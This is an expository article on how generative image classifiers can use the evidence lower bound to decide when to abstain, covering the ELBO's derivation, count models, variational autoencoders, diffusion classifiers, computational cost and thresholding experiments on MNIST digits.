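# Using the evidence lower bound to decide when an image classifier should abstain

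## Classifying by class likelihood, and the option to abstain

An image classifier assigns each image a class from a fixed list, such as digits, species or diagnoses. Most classifiers return a class for every image, even one that fits no class on the list. A classifier with a reject option can instead abstain and leave the image to a person or a slower method. To decide when to abstain, it needs a score that ranks its predictions by how much to trust them. One candidate is the evidence lower bound (ELBO), which approximates the logarithm of the probability that a statistical model gives to the image. When the ELBO is low, the model explains the image poorly and its prediction deserves less trust. In an experiment on handwritten digits in *From pixels to planning*, accuracy was 95.1% on all test images and 99.8% on the half with the highest ELBO.

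Those digits came from MNIST, a benchmark of 60,000 training images and 10,000 test images, each labelled from 0 to 9. Each image is a grid of 28 by 28 pixels, which *Supervised structure learning* (Friston, Da Costa and colleagues, 2023) treats as 784 separate outcomes, each black or white.

### Two routes to a class probability

An ordinary neural network models the class posterior $p(y \mid x)$, the probability of class $y$ given image $x$, directly. The network turns the image into a list of numbers $z$, and its last layer, the softmax, turns $z$ into probabilities. Dhuliawala, Sachan and Allen (2023), in *Variational Classification*, write the softmax as

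$$p(y \mid x) = \frac{\exp(z^\top w_y + b_y)}{\sum_{y'} \exp(z^\top w_{y'} + b_{y'})},$$

where each class has its own weights $w_y$ and offset $b_y$. The exponentials are positive and the division makes them add up to one, so the network produces a full set of class probabilities for any input whatever. A photograph of a shoe gets ten digit probabilities like everything else. Nothing in the formula measures how typical the image is. The usual name for a classifier of this type is discriminative.

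A generative classifier starts from the other end. It models $p(x \mid y)$, the probability of the image given the class, which will go by the name of class evidence here. Bayes' rule then gives the class posterior, as Chen, Inouye and Gao (2025), in *Your VAR Model is Secretly an Efficient and Explainable Generative Classifier*, set out:

$$p(y \mid x) = \frac{p(x \mid y)\, p(y)}{\sum_{y'} p(x \mid y')\, p(y')}.$$

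The prior $p(y)$ is the share of images one expects to come from class $y$ before looking at them. If all ten digits are equally common, every prior is one tenth, and the predicted class is the one with the highest class evidence. The denominator is the total evidence $p(x)$, which is the average of the class evidences, weighted by the priors.

An ordinary network has no counterpart to that denominator, which matters for abstention. Suppose two classes have equal priors, and an image has log class evidences of −90 and −100 nats (a nat is the unit of log probability when logarithms are natural). The posterior of the better class is $1/(1+e^{-10})$, or about 0.99995. An image with log class evidences of −290 and −300 has exactly the same posterior, although the model gives it a probability smaller by a factor of $e^{200}$. The class posterior depends only on how the classes compare, because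 the division cancels any factor they share. A textbook, *Statistical Machine Learning for Astronomy* (2025), illustrates this with languages. Someone who has learned only to tell German from Portuguese might label a Finnish text as one of the two with near certainty, while a fluent speaker of both would notice that it is neither.

*Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* (Li, Kumar and Pathak, 2025) traces generative classifiers back at least to Fisher's discriminant analysis of 1936. Naive Bayes, a later example, assumes for simplicity that the features of an input are independent given the class, which is plainly false of neighbouring pixels. Ng and Jordan compared naive Bayes with its discriminative counterpart, logistic regression, in 2001. According to *Discriminative classification with generative features* (2025), they found that naive Bayes approaches its final error rate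 with fewer examples, but that logistic regression's final error rate is lower. There was therefore little reason to model the image when labelled data was plentiful.

Researchers have returned to the question with better generative models. Li and Pathak's team trained diffusion models, which learn to remove noise from images, and used them as classifiers on benchmarks where the test data differ from the training data. On microscope slides from a hospital absent from the training set, they report 90.8% accuracy, against 78.3% for a network with standard training. The advantage may not extend to every generative model. Chen and colleagues, whose classifier generates images from coarse to fine, did not see the same robustness. They also note that all such classifiers must evaluate $p(x \mid y)$ once for every class, so the computation grows in proportion to the number of classes. It is trivial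 for ten digits but a serious burden for the thousand classes of the ImageNet photograph collection.

### Hidden variables

People write the same digit in many ways, such as with or without a bar through the seven, so a model with a single template for "7" would give most real sevens a very low probability. Generative models handle this variation by adding hidden variables, which are unrecorded quantities that help determine the image. Friston and colleagues use two for MNIST, the class of the digit and the style of the handwriting, where style covers every way of writing a given digit. They assume 128 possible styles. The model first generates a class, then a style $s$ for that class, then the pixels.

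Once class and style are fixed, the pixels in this model are independent of one another, and the probability of the whole image is a product of one number per pixel. But the label on a training image gives only the class, and a test image comes with neither. The class evidence therefore has to take in every style that could have produced the image, weighted by how common the style is:

$$p(x \mid y) = \sum_s p(s \mid y)\, p(x \mid s, y).$$

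With 128 styles for each of ten digits, the sum has 1,280 terms, which a computer can add up immediately. The number of terms grows quickly when there are several style variables. Friston's group suggest a richer model with separate factors for properties such as translation, rotation, stroke width and curvature. If each of those four had 20 settings, every class would need a sum of 160,000 terms, and each further factor with 20 settings would multiply that number by 20. Blei, Kucukelbir and McAuliffe (2016), in *Variational Inference*, give a standard case in which each of $n$ observations belongs to one of $K$ hidden clusters and the evidence is a sum of $K^n$ terms. If the hidden variables are continuous, such as a slant angle, the sum becomes an integral, which has no closed formula in many models.

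### The evidence lower bound

Variational inference replaces the sum with an optimisation. Fix an image $x$ and a class $y$, and take any distribution $q(s)$ over styles. One can think of $q$ as a guess about which style produced the image. The log evidence does not depend on $s$ and the values of $q$ add up to one, so averaging the log evidence under $q$ leaves it unchanged:

$$\log p(x \mid y) = \sum_s q(s) \log p(x \mid y).$$

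By the definition of conditional probability, $p(x \mid y) = p(x, s \mid y) / p(s \mid x, y)$ for every style that could have produced the image. Put this into the sum, multiply and divide by $q(s)$ inside the logarithm, and split the result in two:

$$\log p(x \mid y) = \underbrace{\sum_s q(s) \log \frac{p(x, s \mid y)}{q(s)}}_{\text{ELBO}} + \underbrace{\sum_s q(s) \log \frac{q(s)}{p(s \mid x, y)}}_{\text{divergence}}.$$

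The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the guess $q(s)$ is from the true posterior over styles, $p(s \mid x, y)$. It cannot be negative, because $\log u \le u - 1$ for any positive $u$. Setting $u = p(s \mid x, y)/q(s)$ and averaging under $q$ shows that minus the divergence is at most zero. The ELBO is therefore never larger than the log evidence, and the two are equal exactly when $q$ is the true posterior. *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026) derives the bound the same way, while Blei and colleagues derive it by expanding the divergence.

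The identity is useful because the true posterior over styles, which depends on the intractable evidence, appears only in the divergence. Computing the ELBO requires only $p(s \mid y)$, $p(x \mid s, y)$ and $q$. Since the log evidence is fixed for a given image and model, any change to $q$ that raises the ELBO lowers the divergence by the same amount. In practice, when there are many hidden variables, we restrict $q$ to a convenient family. Kenny (2025), in *Active Inference in Discrete State Spaces from First Principles*, describes the common choice, the mean field approximation, in which $q$ is a product of separate distributions that the algorithm updates one at a time.

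For example, suppose a class has two styles, A and B, each with prior probability 0.5, and an image has probability 0.08 under style A and 0.02 under style B. The class evidence is 0.05, and its logarithm is −3.00 nats. If $q$ gives each style 0.5, the ELBO is −3.22 and the divergence is 0.22. The true posterior gives 0.8 to A and 0.2 to B. If $q$ equals this posterior, the divergence is 0 and the ELBO is −3.00.

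In real models some gap usually remains. *Indirect Variational Inference*, a 2026 paper on earnings data, notes that the gap may be substantial when $q$ is restricted to a family such as the Gaussian distributions. *Generative Frontiers* (2026), which concerns language models, warns that ELBOs from models with different hidden structures are not safely comparable, because each model has its own gap. A classifier that abstains on low ELBOs avoids part of this problem, since one model scores all the images. But the gap can also vary from image to image, so a low ELBO may come from an improbable image or from a poor $q$, and one cannot tell which from the ELBO alone.

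If we treat the class as another hidden variable and let $q$ be a distribution over pairs of class and style, the same derivation gives a lower bound on the total evidence, $\log p(x)$. A single model therefore gives an ELBO for each class and one for the image regardless of class.

### Fit, complexity and free energy

Writing $p(x, s \mid y)$ as $p(s \mid y)\, p(x \mid s, y)$ and regrouping the terms gives the ELBO a more intuitive form:

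$$\text{ELBO} = \underbrace{\sum_s q(s) \log p(x \mid s, y)}_{\text{fit}} - \underbrace{\sum_s q(s) \log \frac{q(s)}{p(s \mid y)}}_{\text{complexity}}.$$

Fit is high when the styles that $q$ favours tend to produce the image's pixels. Complexity measures how far $q$ moves from the prior over styles, and is subtracted from the fit. In the toy case, with $q$ at the true posterior, the fit is −2.80 and the complexity is 0.19, which gives −3.00 after rounding. If $q$ instead explains an image entirely by one style with a prior probability of 1 in 128, the complexity is $\log 128$, or 4.85 nats, however well the style matches. A perfectly legible digit in a rare style can therefore score lower than a slightly smudged one in a common style.

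Much of the work on MNIST that bears on abstention comes from neuroscience, where researchers prefer to use variational free energy. This is the ELBO with its sign reversed, so a low free energy means a high ELBO. The name comes from physics. Kenny recounts that Hinton and his collaborators recognised the quantity as formally identical to Helmholtz free energy, the energy in a system available for work. These researchers also call the fit term "accuracy", which is easily confused with the share of images a classifier gets right. Friston and colleagues mistakenly write that free energy is zero when $q$ matches the true posterior. The divergence is zero at that point, but the free energy equals minus the log evidence, as their next sentence correctly states.

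### The reject option

Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, define a selective classifier as a predictor $h$ together with a confidence score $g$ and a threshold $\tau$. The classifier returns the class $h(x)$ if $g(x) \ge \tau$ and abstains otherwise. The prediction and the score can come from different calculations. In the digit experiment, the prediction came from the class posterior and the score came from the ELBO.

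Two quantities describe how such a classifier performs. Coverage is the share of inputs on which it answers, and selective risk is the error rate among those answers:

$$\text{coverage}(\tau) = P\big(g(X) \ge \tau\big), \qquad \text{selective risk}(\tau) = P\big(h(X) \ne Y \mid g(X) \ge \tau\big).$$

Here $X$ is a random image and $Y$ is its true class. We can estimate coverage and selective risk by counting on a test set. If a classifier answers on 800 of 1,000 images and gets 8 of those wrong, its coverage is 0.8 and its selective risk is 8/800, or 0.01. Selective accuracy is one minus the selective risk, here 99%. At zero coverage, selective risk is undefined because there are no answers to count.

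These results depend only on how the score ranks the images. Thresholding the ELBO accepts the same images as thresholding its exponential, provided the threshold is converted too, so the classifier doesn't need to turn log probabilities back into probabilities. Free energy works equally well if the classifier answers when the score is below the threshold. *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (Rabanser, 2025) uses that convention for uncertainty scores, so readers comparing papers have to check the direction of the inequality.

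Raising the threshold lowers coverage or leaves it unchanged, but it doesn't necessarily reduce selective risk. If errors were spread evenly over high and low scores, abstaining would discard right and wrong answers in the same proportion, and the error rate would not change. Using the ELBO to abstain therefore helps only if the classifier's mistakes are concentrated among images that are improbable under its model. This has to be tested experimentally, because an image can be probable under the model and still be ambiguous between two classes.

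The reject option predates modern neural networks. C. K. Chow studied it for machines that read printed characters in 1957, and in 1970 he returned to the tradeoff between errors and rejections and gave an optimal rule for a fixed penalty for rejecting. El-Yaniv and Wiener formalised selective classification for modern machine learning in 2010. The most common score today is the softmax response, the largest class probability that an ordinary network outputs. It requires no generative model and no extra computation, but Rabanser notes that it tends to be overconfident on ambiguous and unrecognisable inputs.

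### The procedure in order

For a generative classifier, adding a reject option takes five steps.

1. Compute the evidence. For each class, fit $q$ to the image and record the ELBO, then combine the classes by Bayes' rule to get a prediction and an ELBO for the whole image.
2. Choose a score. The total evidence, the evidence of the winning class and the class posterior are all available at this point, and they can rank the same images differently.
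3. Set a threshold, using labelled images that played no part in training.
4. Measure coverage and selective risk on a separate test set, over a range of thresholds as well as at the chosen one.
5. Check for failure. Look at the errors that scored above the threshold, and test the classifier under distribution shift, that is, on images that differ from those behind its training and its threshold.

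## Computing the evidence for each class

The hidden variables and the way to obtain $q$ depend on the kind of generative model. In a count model, the hidden variable is a style from a finite list, and a computer can sum over all the styles. In a variational autoencoder, the hidden variables are a list of continuous numbers, and a neural network supplies $q$. In a diffusion model, they are noisy copies of the image. Diffusion models handle photographs far better than count models do, but the number they usually produce is only loosely a log probability, which matters when thresholding it.

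### Models that store counts

The digit model of Friston and colleagues uses the 512 most informative of each image's 784 pixels. For each pixel, and each combination of class and style, it stores two Dirichlet counts, which record how often the pixel was on and how often it was off in the training images of that class and style. Both counts start at 1/16, so no pixel value has zero probability. During training, each image either adds its pixels to the counts of the most likely existing style or opens a new style. A grey pixel adds a fraction to both counts, because the model treats its intensity as the probability of being on.

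Suppose that, under one class and style, a pixel has count $a$ for on and count $b$ for off. The obvious estimate of the probability that it is on is $a/(a+b)$. An estimate of 0.9 from ten images is shakier than the same estimate from a thousand, however, and the Dirichlet distribution describes this uncertainty. It is a distribution over possible values of the pixel probability, and it narrows as the counts grow. Since the probability is itself uncertain, the ELBO uses the average of its logarithm:

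$$\mathbb{E}[\log p(\text{on})] = \psi(a) - \psi(a+b).$$

Here $\psi$ is the digamma function, the derivative of the logarithm of the gamma function. For large counts $\psi(a)$ is close to $\log a$, but it falls much faster as $a$ approaches zero. At $a = 5$, $\psi(a)$ is 1.51 and $\log a$ is 1.61. At $a = 1/16$, they are −16.48 and −2.77.

Pixels are independent given class and style, so the expected log likelihood of a whole image is a sum over pixels. Call it $\ell(s, y)$. For a fixed class, the best $q$ weights each style by its prior times $e^{\ell(s,y)}$, and putting that $q$ into the ELBO gives

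$$\text{ELBO}_y = \log \sum_s p(s \mid y)\, e^{\ell(s, y)}.$$

With 512 pixels, 128 styles and ten classes, this takes about 655,000 table lookups per image, which is very little work.

The published equations treat class and style as two hidden variables with separate distributions, which can loosen the bound. For example, an image might look equally like style 3 of a four and style 17 of a nine. The true posterior covers only those two pairs, but a product of separate distributions that covers both must also cover style 17 of a four and style 3 of a nine, which may look nothing like the image. The best product puts all its probability on one of the two matching pairs, leaving a gap of $\log 2$, or 0.69 nats. The approximation alone therefore slightly lowers an ambiguous image's score.

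### A three-pixel example

A looser $q$ can cause worse problems. Suppose images have three pixels and belong to one of two classes with equal priors. Class 1 has two equally likely styles. In the first, the pixels are on with probabilities (0.9, 0.9, 0.1), and in the second with probabilities (0.1, 0.9, 0.9). Class 2 has one style, with probabilities (0.5, 0.5, 0.5). We know these probabilities exactly, so we don't need digamma functions. The image to classify is (1, 1, 0).

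Under the first style of class 1, the image has probability 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.729. Under the second, it has probability 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.009. The evidence for class 1 is the average of the two, 0.369, and its logarithm is −0.997 nats. Class 2 has evidence 0.125, or −2.079 nats. Class 1 has the higher posterior probability, 0.75.

We can replace the sum over styles with an ELBO. If $q$ puts all its weight on the first style, the class 1 ELBO is $\log(0.5 \times 0.729)$, or −1.009, only 0.012 below the log evidence. If $q$ weights the two styles equally, the ELBO is the average of $\log 0.729$ and $\log 0.009$, which is −2.513. Class 2 has only one style, so its ELBO equals its log evidence, −2.079. With equal weights, the classifier therefore picks class 2, even though the model and the image are the same.

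The even split gives such a low ELBO because the ELBO averages logarithms. The split puts half of the weight on a style that barely explains the image, and the logarithm of 0.009 pulls the average down. The class evidence averages the probabilities themselves, so the least a poor style can contribute is zero.

### Averages of logarithms and logarithms of averages

The published equations of the count models differ in the same way from the code that runs them. In *Renormalising Generative Models for Active Inference*, Zaghw, Pashea and colleagues (2026), including Friston, translated the Matlab routines behind *From pixels to planning* into Python and compared them with the equations. The equations use the average log probability, $\mathbb{E}[\log A]$, where $A$ is an entry in a probability table. The routines use the log of the average, $\log \mathbb{E}[A]$, which for a pixel is $\log \frac{a}{a+b}$.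 The average log is never larger than the log of the average.

The gap between the code's formula and the published one depends on the counts. Suppose a style is based on a single training image with some pixel fully on, so that pixel's counts are 1.0625 for on and 0.0625 for off. For a test image with the pixel off, the code's formula gives −2.89 nats and the published one gives −16.09. If a style is based on 100 images and the pixel was off in five of them, the values are −2.98 and −3.08, so the choice of formula hardly matters. But if the pixel was on in all 100, the values are −7.38 and −21.08. More images with the pixel on do not close this gap, because it depends on the count for off, which is still 1/16.

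Zaghw and colleagues note that the two versions give similar results when beliefs about the hidden states are sharp and the Dirichlet distributions are concentrated. Friston's group found about 50 common styles for most digits, with the rest appearing only once or twice, so the distributions for a rare style may be diffuse. Under the published formula, a legible digit in a rare style could lose many nats over a few mismatched pixels and fall below a threshold that it would clear under the code's formula. Grey pixels reduce the effect because they add fractions to both counts.

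The code multiplies the average pixel probabilities, which is well justified for scoring a new black-and-white image. If the pixel tables are independent, this product is exactly the probability of the image under a given style, averaged over uncertainty about the tables. The average log is a further lower bound on the logarithm of that probability. Either can serve as a confidence score, but a threshold tuned for one does not carry over to the other, so anyone who reimplements the method from the equations may accept a different set of images.

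Nobody has measured how large this effect is on digits. Zaghw's team tested the routines on a simulated drone scene and a simplified Pong-like game, and did not examine the code for the 2023 digit model. The other differences they list, such as how the routines carry information forward in time, matter less for a single still image.

### Variational autoencoders

A list of 128 styles describes handwriting only crudely and would be useless for photographs. A variational autoencoder (VAE) replaces the list with a vector $z$ of continuous numbers, typically a few dozen to about a hundred. A neural network called the decoder turns $z$ into a distribution over images. The sum over styles becomes an intractable integral over $z$, so a second network, the encoder, computes $q$ directly from the image.

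van de Ven, Li and Tolias (2021), in *Class-Incremental Learning with Generative Classifiers*, trained a separate VAE for each class. Their encoder outputs a mean $\mu_j$ and a standard deviation $\sigma_j$ for each component of $z$, and the prior on $z$ is a standard normal distribution. For class $y$,

$$\text{ELBO}_y(x) = \mathbb{E}_{q(z \mid x)}\big[\log p(x \mid z)\big] - \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_j \big(\mu_j^2 + \sigma_j^2 - 1 - \log \sigma_j^2\big).$$

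The last sum is the complexity term for Gaussian distributions. The decoder is also Gaussian, with variance one for every pixel, so the fit term is minus half the squared error between the image and its reconstruction, plus a constant. Computing it requires running the encoder, drawing a $z$ from $q$, running the decoder and measuring the error, once for each class with that class's networks. The results are log densities because the pixels are continuous, and for a 784-pixel image the constant is −720 nats. This constant is the same for all classes and images, so it doesn't affect the prediction or the ranking.

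The design uses separate networks so that one can add an eleventh class without retraining the other ten. However, the encoder for threes was trained only on threes, and at test time it also receives sevens, smudges and other images. Its $q$ may be poor for these images, which lowers the ELBO for reasons that have little to do with how probable the image is. This does no harm when the image is a seven, since the class for threes should score lower than the class for sevens anyway. But for a strange image unlike anything the encoders were trained on, all ten bounds may be loose by unknown amounts.

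The alternative is one VAE that takes the class as an extra input. Li, Bradshaw and Sharma (2019), in *Are Generative Classifiers More Robust to Adversarial Attacks?*, built several versions that differ in the order in which the model generates the image, the class and $z$. Some of them are not generative classifiers, even though they have a hidden variable. In these, the image comes first and the class follows from it, so $p(x)$ cancels in Bayes' rule and the score does not measure whether the image is typical. To abstain on unlikely images, a classifier needs a model that generates the image from the class or from $z$.

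### Importance sampling

Better estimates of the class evidence do not require a better encoder. Burda, Grosse and Salakhutdinov (2015), in *Importance Weighted Autoencoders*, draw $k$ samples from $q$, compute a weight for each, and average the weights before taking the logarithm:

$$\text{ELBO}_y^{(k)} = \mathbb{E}\left[\log \frac{w_1 + \dots + w_k}{k}\right], \qquad \text{where } w_i = \frac{p(x, z_i \mid y)}{q(z_i \mid x, y)}.$$

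Dividing by $q$ corrects for $q$ drawing some values of $z$ more often than the model would. With $k = 1$, the bound is the ordinary ELBO. Burda and colleagues prove that adding samples never loosens the bound and that, if the weights are bounded, it approaches the log evidence as $k$ grows. They remark that $q$ may still be good enough if only about a fifth of its samples fall in the right region.

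In the three-pixel example with the even split, each sampled style gives a weight of 0.729 or 0.009 with equal probability. The bound is −2.513 with one sample and −1.755 with two, which is enough to make class 1 the winner again. With ten samples it is −1.055, close to the true value of −0.997. *Importance Weighting and Variational Inference* (2018) attributes the improvement to the estimate being less spread out. An average of many weights is less likely to fall near zero, where the logarithm is very negative.

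These are averages over repeated draws, and a single estimate can be above or below the log evidence. If two samples both come from the first style, the estimate is $\log 0.729$, or −0.316, which is too high. A classifier that uses few samples therefore has a noisy confidence score, and it can accept an image near the threshold on one run and reject it on the next unless the random draws are fixed.

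The number of samples used to estimate the evidence varies widely. Van de Ven and colleagues used 10,000 per class, which for ten classes means 100,000 decoder passes per image. Li, Bradshaw and Sharma used ten per class. The same estimator works for a VAE that isn't conditioned on class, where it gives the total evidence directly. Glazunov and Zarras (2022) use it that way in *Do Bayesian Variational Autoencoders Know What They Don't Know?* to look for inputs unlike the training data.

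Tighter bounds cannot make up for a model that fits the images poorly. The two models in Li, Bradshaw and Sharma's paper that generate the image from both the class and $z$ exceeded 98% accuracy on MNIST but stayed below 50% on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. Most recent work on generative classifiers for photographs uses diffusion models.

### Denoising error as evidence

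A diffusion model defines a series of increasingly noisy copies of an image. The copy at step $t$ is

$$x_t = \sqrt{\bar{\alpha}_t}\, x + \sqrt{1 - \bar{\alpha}_t}\, \epsilon,$$

where $\epsilon$ is Gaussian noise and $\bar{\alpha}_t$ falls from nearly one to nearly zero, often over 1,000 steps. A network receives the noisy copy and a class, and predicts the noise. The noisy copies are the hidden variables, and the procedure that adds the noise serves as $q$. Unlike a VAE's encoder, this $q$ has nothing to learn.

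The classifier rests on a simple idea: the right class should help the network to predict the noise. Li, Prabhudesai and colleagues (2023), in *Your Diffusion Model is Secretly a Zero-Shot Classifier*, start from the ELBO, which for a diffusion model is a sum of squared prediction errors with a weight $w_t$ for each step, plus a constant and a term for the last step of denoising. They drop that last term as small, set every weight to one and average over steps. The score for class $y$ is then

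$$-\,\mathbb{E}_{t, \epsilon}\,\big\| \epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(x_t, y) \big\|^2,$$

where $\epsilon_\theta$ is the network's prediction. One adds noise to the image, asks the network for the noise under each class, and picks the class with the smallest average error. In a text-to-image model such as Stable Diffusion, a prompt containing the class name takes the place of $y$, so the classifier needs no training of its own.

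Setting the weights to one means that the score no longer bounds the log evidence. Li and Yan (2024), in *A Score-Based Density Formula, with Applications in Diffusion Generative Models*, derive the weights that a log density requires:

$$\log p(x) \approx C - \sum_{t=1}^{T} \frac{1 - \alpha_{t+1}}{2(1 - \bar{\alpha}_t)}\; \mathbb{E}_\epsilon \big\| \epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(x_t) \big\|^2.$$

Here $\alpha_t$ is the share of the signal's variance that survives step $t$, and $\bar{\alpha}_t$ is the product of these shares up to that step. The approximation becomes accurate as the number of steps grows and the network's predictions improve, which helps to explain why a diffusion model's ELBO can replace the log likelihood. On a common schedule, where $1-\alpha_t$ rises evenly from 0.0001 to 0.02 over 1,000 steps, the weight is about 0.60 at the first step and 0.0055 at step 500. Errors on almost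 clean images therefore count over a hundred times as much in a log density as errors halfway through. Weighting all steps equally shifts the emphasis from fine texture to overall shape.

That shift helps classification. Li, Prabhudesai and their co-authors report that departing from the uniform weights used in training hurt accuracy, and that when they classified pet breeds from a single step, steps near the middle of the range gave the best accuracy. *Text-to-Image Diffusion Models are Zero-Shot Classifiers* (2023) goes further and chooses weights for accuracy. It divides the steps into 20 groups, fits a weight to each by logistic regression on labelled images, and then uses a simple function that resembles the fitted weights. Li, Kumar and Pathak, whose diffusion classifiers did well on hospital slides, also use the reweighted training loss in place of the log evidence.

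The case for reweighting is weaker for abstention, because thresholding requires comparing scores across images, whereas choosing a class only requires comparing scores for one image. A reweighted score may rank images quite differently from their log evidence. For instance, it might favour images with simple shapes whose noise is easy to predict, whatever their texture. Often the score does not refer to pixels. *How Do Diffusion Classifiers Decide?* (2026), for example, uses Stable Diffusion 2, which first compresses the image with an autoencoder, so the score approximates the probability of the compressed code. For some tasks, the paper averages only over steps 800 to 999, where the image is almost entirely noise.

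### Sharing the noise across classes

The prediction error varies widely between noise draws. Li, Prabhudesai and colleagues found that thousands of independent draws per class were not enough to tell classes apart reliably, so they drew one set of steps and noises and used it for every class. To illustrate, they compared the prompts "Great Pyrenees" and "Samoyed" on a photograph of a Great Pyrenees dog, using four noise draws. The error for a single prompt swung widely between draws, but the difference between the prompts was much steadier, because a draw that produces a large error under one prompt also does so under the other.

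Using the same random draws for each class makes this a paired comparison. If the error has a standard deviation of 10 under each of two classes, the difference between classes has a standard deviation of 14.1 with independent draws. With shared draws and a correlation of 0.99 between the errors, it falls to 1.4, so the same precision takes a hundredth of the samples. *BiGain* (Liu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) also describes shared draws as a paired comparison and keeps them when speeding up the network.

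However, sharing draws between classes does not make each class's own score more precise. In the same example, the average over 250 shared draws has a standard error of 0.09 for the difference between classes but 0.63 for either class alone. A threshold on the evidence depends on the scores themselves, so enough draws to pick a class may be too few to decide whether to abstain. Papers that report only accuracy give little guidance on how many draws that decision needs.

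*Noise Matters* (2025) reports that a diffusion classifier's results still depend on which noise it draws when comparing classes, and proposes learning a "matching noise" from a few labelled examples. The learned noise makes predictions more stable, but an error computed with it no longer estimates the ELBO, which is an average over random Gaussian noise.

### The cost and how to reduce it

With $C$ classes and $N$ noise draws, a diffusion classifier runs its network $C \times N$ times per image, while an ordinary classifier runs once. Li, Prabhudesai and colleagues reduced the number of passes by working in stages. For a benchmark of 37 cat and dog breeds, they tried every class 25 times, kept the five with the lowest error and tried those 225 more times. This takes 2,050 passes, compared with 9,250 for trying every class 250 times. It still took 18 seconds per image on a consumer graphics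 card, and classifying an ImageNet photograph into one of 1,000 classes took about 1,000 seconds.

Pruning is safe only if the first stage keeps the right class. *Demystifying Numerosity in Diffusion Models* (2025) applied the method to counting objects, with 50 possible answers. A shortlist of five contained the right number only 14.3% of the time, and a shortlist of 20 only 54.1%. *Just Leaf It* (2024) prunes through a tree of labels, discarding whole branches of related classes before comparing individual ones. This saves the most computation when there are many classes, but a mistake high in the tree permanently removes the right answer.

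One can also reduce the computation in each pass. *BiGain* merges or downsamples parts of the image representation inside the network and is designed to preserve edges and texture, which matter more for recognition than for generating attractive pictures. On the pet breeds, its downsampling variant reduced computation by about 14% and lowered accuracy from 81.0% to 79.9%. An earlier merging method, designed for image generation, reduced computation by about 10% and lowered accuracy by eight percentage points.

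Chen and colleagues made a much larger saving by abandoning diffusion. Their model turns the image into tokens, entries from a fixed codebook, and predicts them from coarse to fine. The probability of all the tokens given the class is a product of the individual predictions, which a single pass computes exactly, without an ELBO. The coarse tokens come first and are few, so they provide a cheap way to prune. The first five of the model's scales contain 55 of its 680 tokens. The full method, A-VARC+, narrows 100 classes to ten with the first six scales, then to three with all of them, and takes extra care over those three. Chen's team compared it with other classifiers on 100 ImageNet classes:

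| Classifier | Accuracy | Billions of operations per image |
|---|---|---|
| Diffusion, 25 draws per class | 86.3% | 286,288 |
| Diffusion, two stages | 90.3% | 415,056 |
| Coarse-to-fine tokens, one pass per class | 83.3% | 14,105 |
| A-VARC+ | 89.3% | 4,649 |
| ResNet-50, an ordinary network | 91.9% | 4.1 |

A-VARC+ needs 89 times less computation than the two-stage diffusion classifier and is one point less accurate. But it needs over 1,000 times more than an ordinary network that is more accurate than either. Faster image generation does not necessarily help with classification. A diffusion-like model designed to generate images in one step reached only 50.3% accuracy with 25 draws per class.

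Exact token probabilities also have problems as confidence scores. When Chen and colleagues added a little noise to an image's internal representation, the reconstructed picture looked the same, but 69% of the tokens changed and the likelihood changed noticeably. They smooth the likelihood by summing the probabilities of several slightly noisy versions, and using ten versions raises accuracy from 83.3% to 88.3%. They also fine-tune the model to lower the likelihood of images paired with the wrong class. Both changes are sensible for classification, but fine-tuning the model to separate classes makes its likelihoods a less direct measure of how probable images are.

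### From class evidence to total evidence

Once every class has an ELBO, combining them is straightforward. Replacing each class evidence with something smaller can only lower their weighted average, the total evidence. Hence

$$\log p(x) \ge \log \sum_y p(y)\, e^{\text{ELBO}_y(x)}.$$

*A Causal View on Robustness of Neural Networks* (Zhang, Zhang and Li, 2020) uses this bound to adapt a classifier to shifted digits without labels. Its formula has no separate prior term because each ELBO bounds the joint probability of image and class, and so already contains $\log p(y)$. With ELBOs for $p(x \mid y)$, the formula needs $\log p(y)$ added to each one.

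In the three-pixel example with equal priors, the total evidence is 0.247, or −1.398 nats. With the good $q$ for class 1, the bound is −1.408. With the even split, it is −2.273. If $\delta_y$ is the gap for class $y$, the gap in the total is

$$-\log \sum_y p(y \mid x)\, e^{-\delta_y},$$

so looseness matters mainly for classes that have a substantial posterior. A terrible bound for a class that was never in contention costs almost nothing. For the same reason, a classifier may leave pruned classes out of the sum. The result is still a lower bound, and a close one if the pruned classes really were improbable.

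Log evidences of −800 nats are ordinary for images, and standard double-precision arithmetic rounds $e^{-800}$ to zero. The usual remedy is to subtract the largest log evidence from every term before exponentiating, then add it back after taking the logarithm of the sum. Most numerical libraries provide this routine as log-sum-exp.

Diffusion scores fit this formula only with the proper weights and the sum over steps restored. Averaging over 1,000 steps instead of summing divides every class score by 1,000. This leaves the winning class unchanged, but it shrinks a difference of 10 nats between two classes to 0.01 and turns a posterior of 0.99995 into about 0.5. The scale of the scores therefore matters when a classifier reports class posteriors or adds up evidence over classes.

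## What thresholding did on handwritten digits

Karl Friston, a neuroscientist at University College London, led two experiments that thresholded the ELBO on MNIST digits. The first, from 2023, used the count model described above. The second, in *From pixels to planning*, used a hierarchy of image patches. In both, accuracy rose steeply when the classifier abstained on images with low ELBOs. Neither paper makes clear whether the model had been trained on these images.

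### A model that grows its own list of styles

Friston and colleagues smoothed the digits, evened out their contrast and trained on the first 2,048 images of each digit, or 20,480 in all. The model started with one style per digit. For every further image, it had to choose between the most likely existing style and a new one. The choice depends partly on which option gives the image the higher ELBO. It also depends on mutual information, which here measures how much the pixels reveal about the class and style: the model does not accept a new style that would reduce it. Finally, there is a prior. If the model has found $n$ of an assumed 128 styles, the prior log odds in favour of an existing style are

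$$\log \frac{n/128}{1 - n/128}.$$

With 32 styles on the list, this is −1.10 nats, which favours a new style. With 96, it is +1.10 nats, so a new style has to fit the image noticeably better than the old ones.

If all 128 styles were equally common, about 1,500 images of a digit would make it 99.9% certain that the training images included every style. The paper gives a figure of about 880, but that is the number needed to include any one particular style. Both figures are below the 2,048 images used. But the styles were far from equally common, and about 16 covered most images of the digit 1. If a test image has a style that never appeared in training, nothing in the model matches it well, and its ELBO will be low even if a person can read it easily.

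Accuracy was about 96% on all images. It rose with the threshold and reached 100% on the few thousand images with the highest ELBOs.

The authors then pruned the model by setting small counts to zero where this increased the evidence for the model as a whole. Pruning removed 65,448 of 2,336,768 parameters, or 2.8%, and raised the log evidence by 5.53 nats per pixel, which comes to about 2,800 nats over 512 pixels. Accuracy went from 96.12% to 96.14%, or two more correct answers per 10,000 images. (The parameter total is puzzling, since 512 pixels with two outcomes each, ten digits and 128 styles would need only 1,310,720.)

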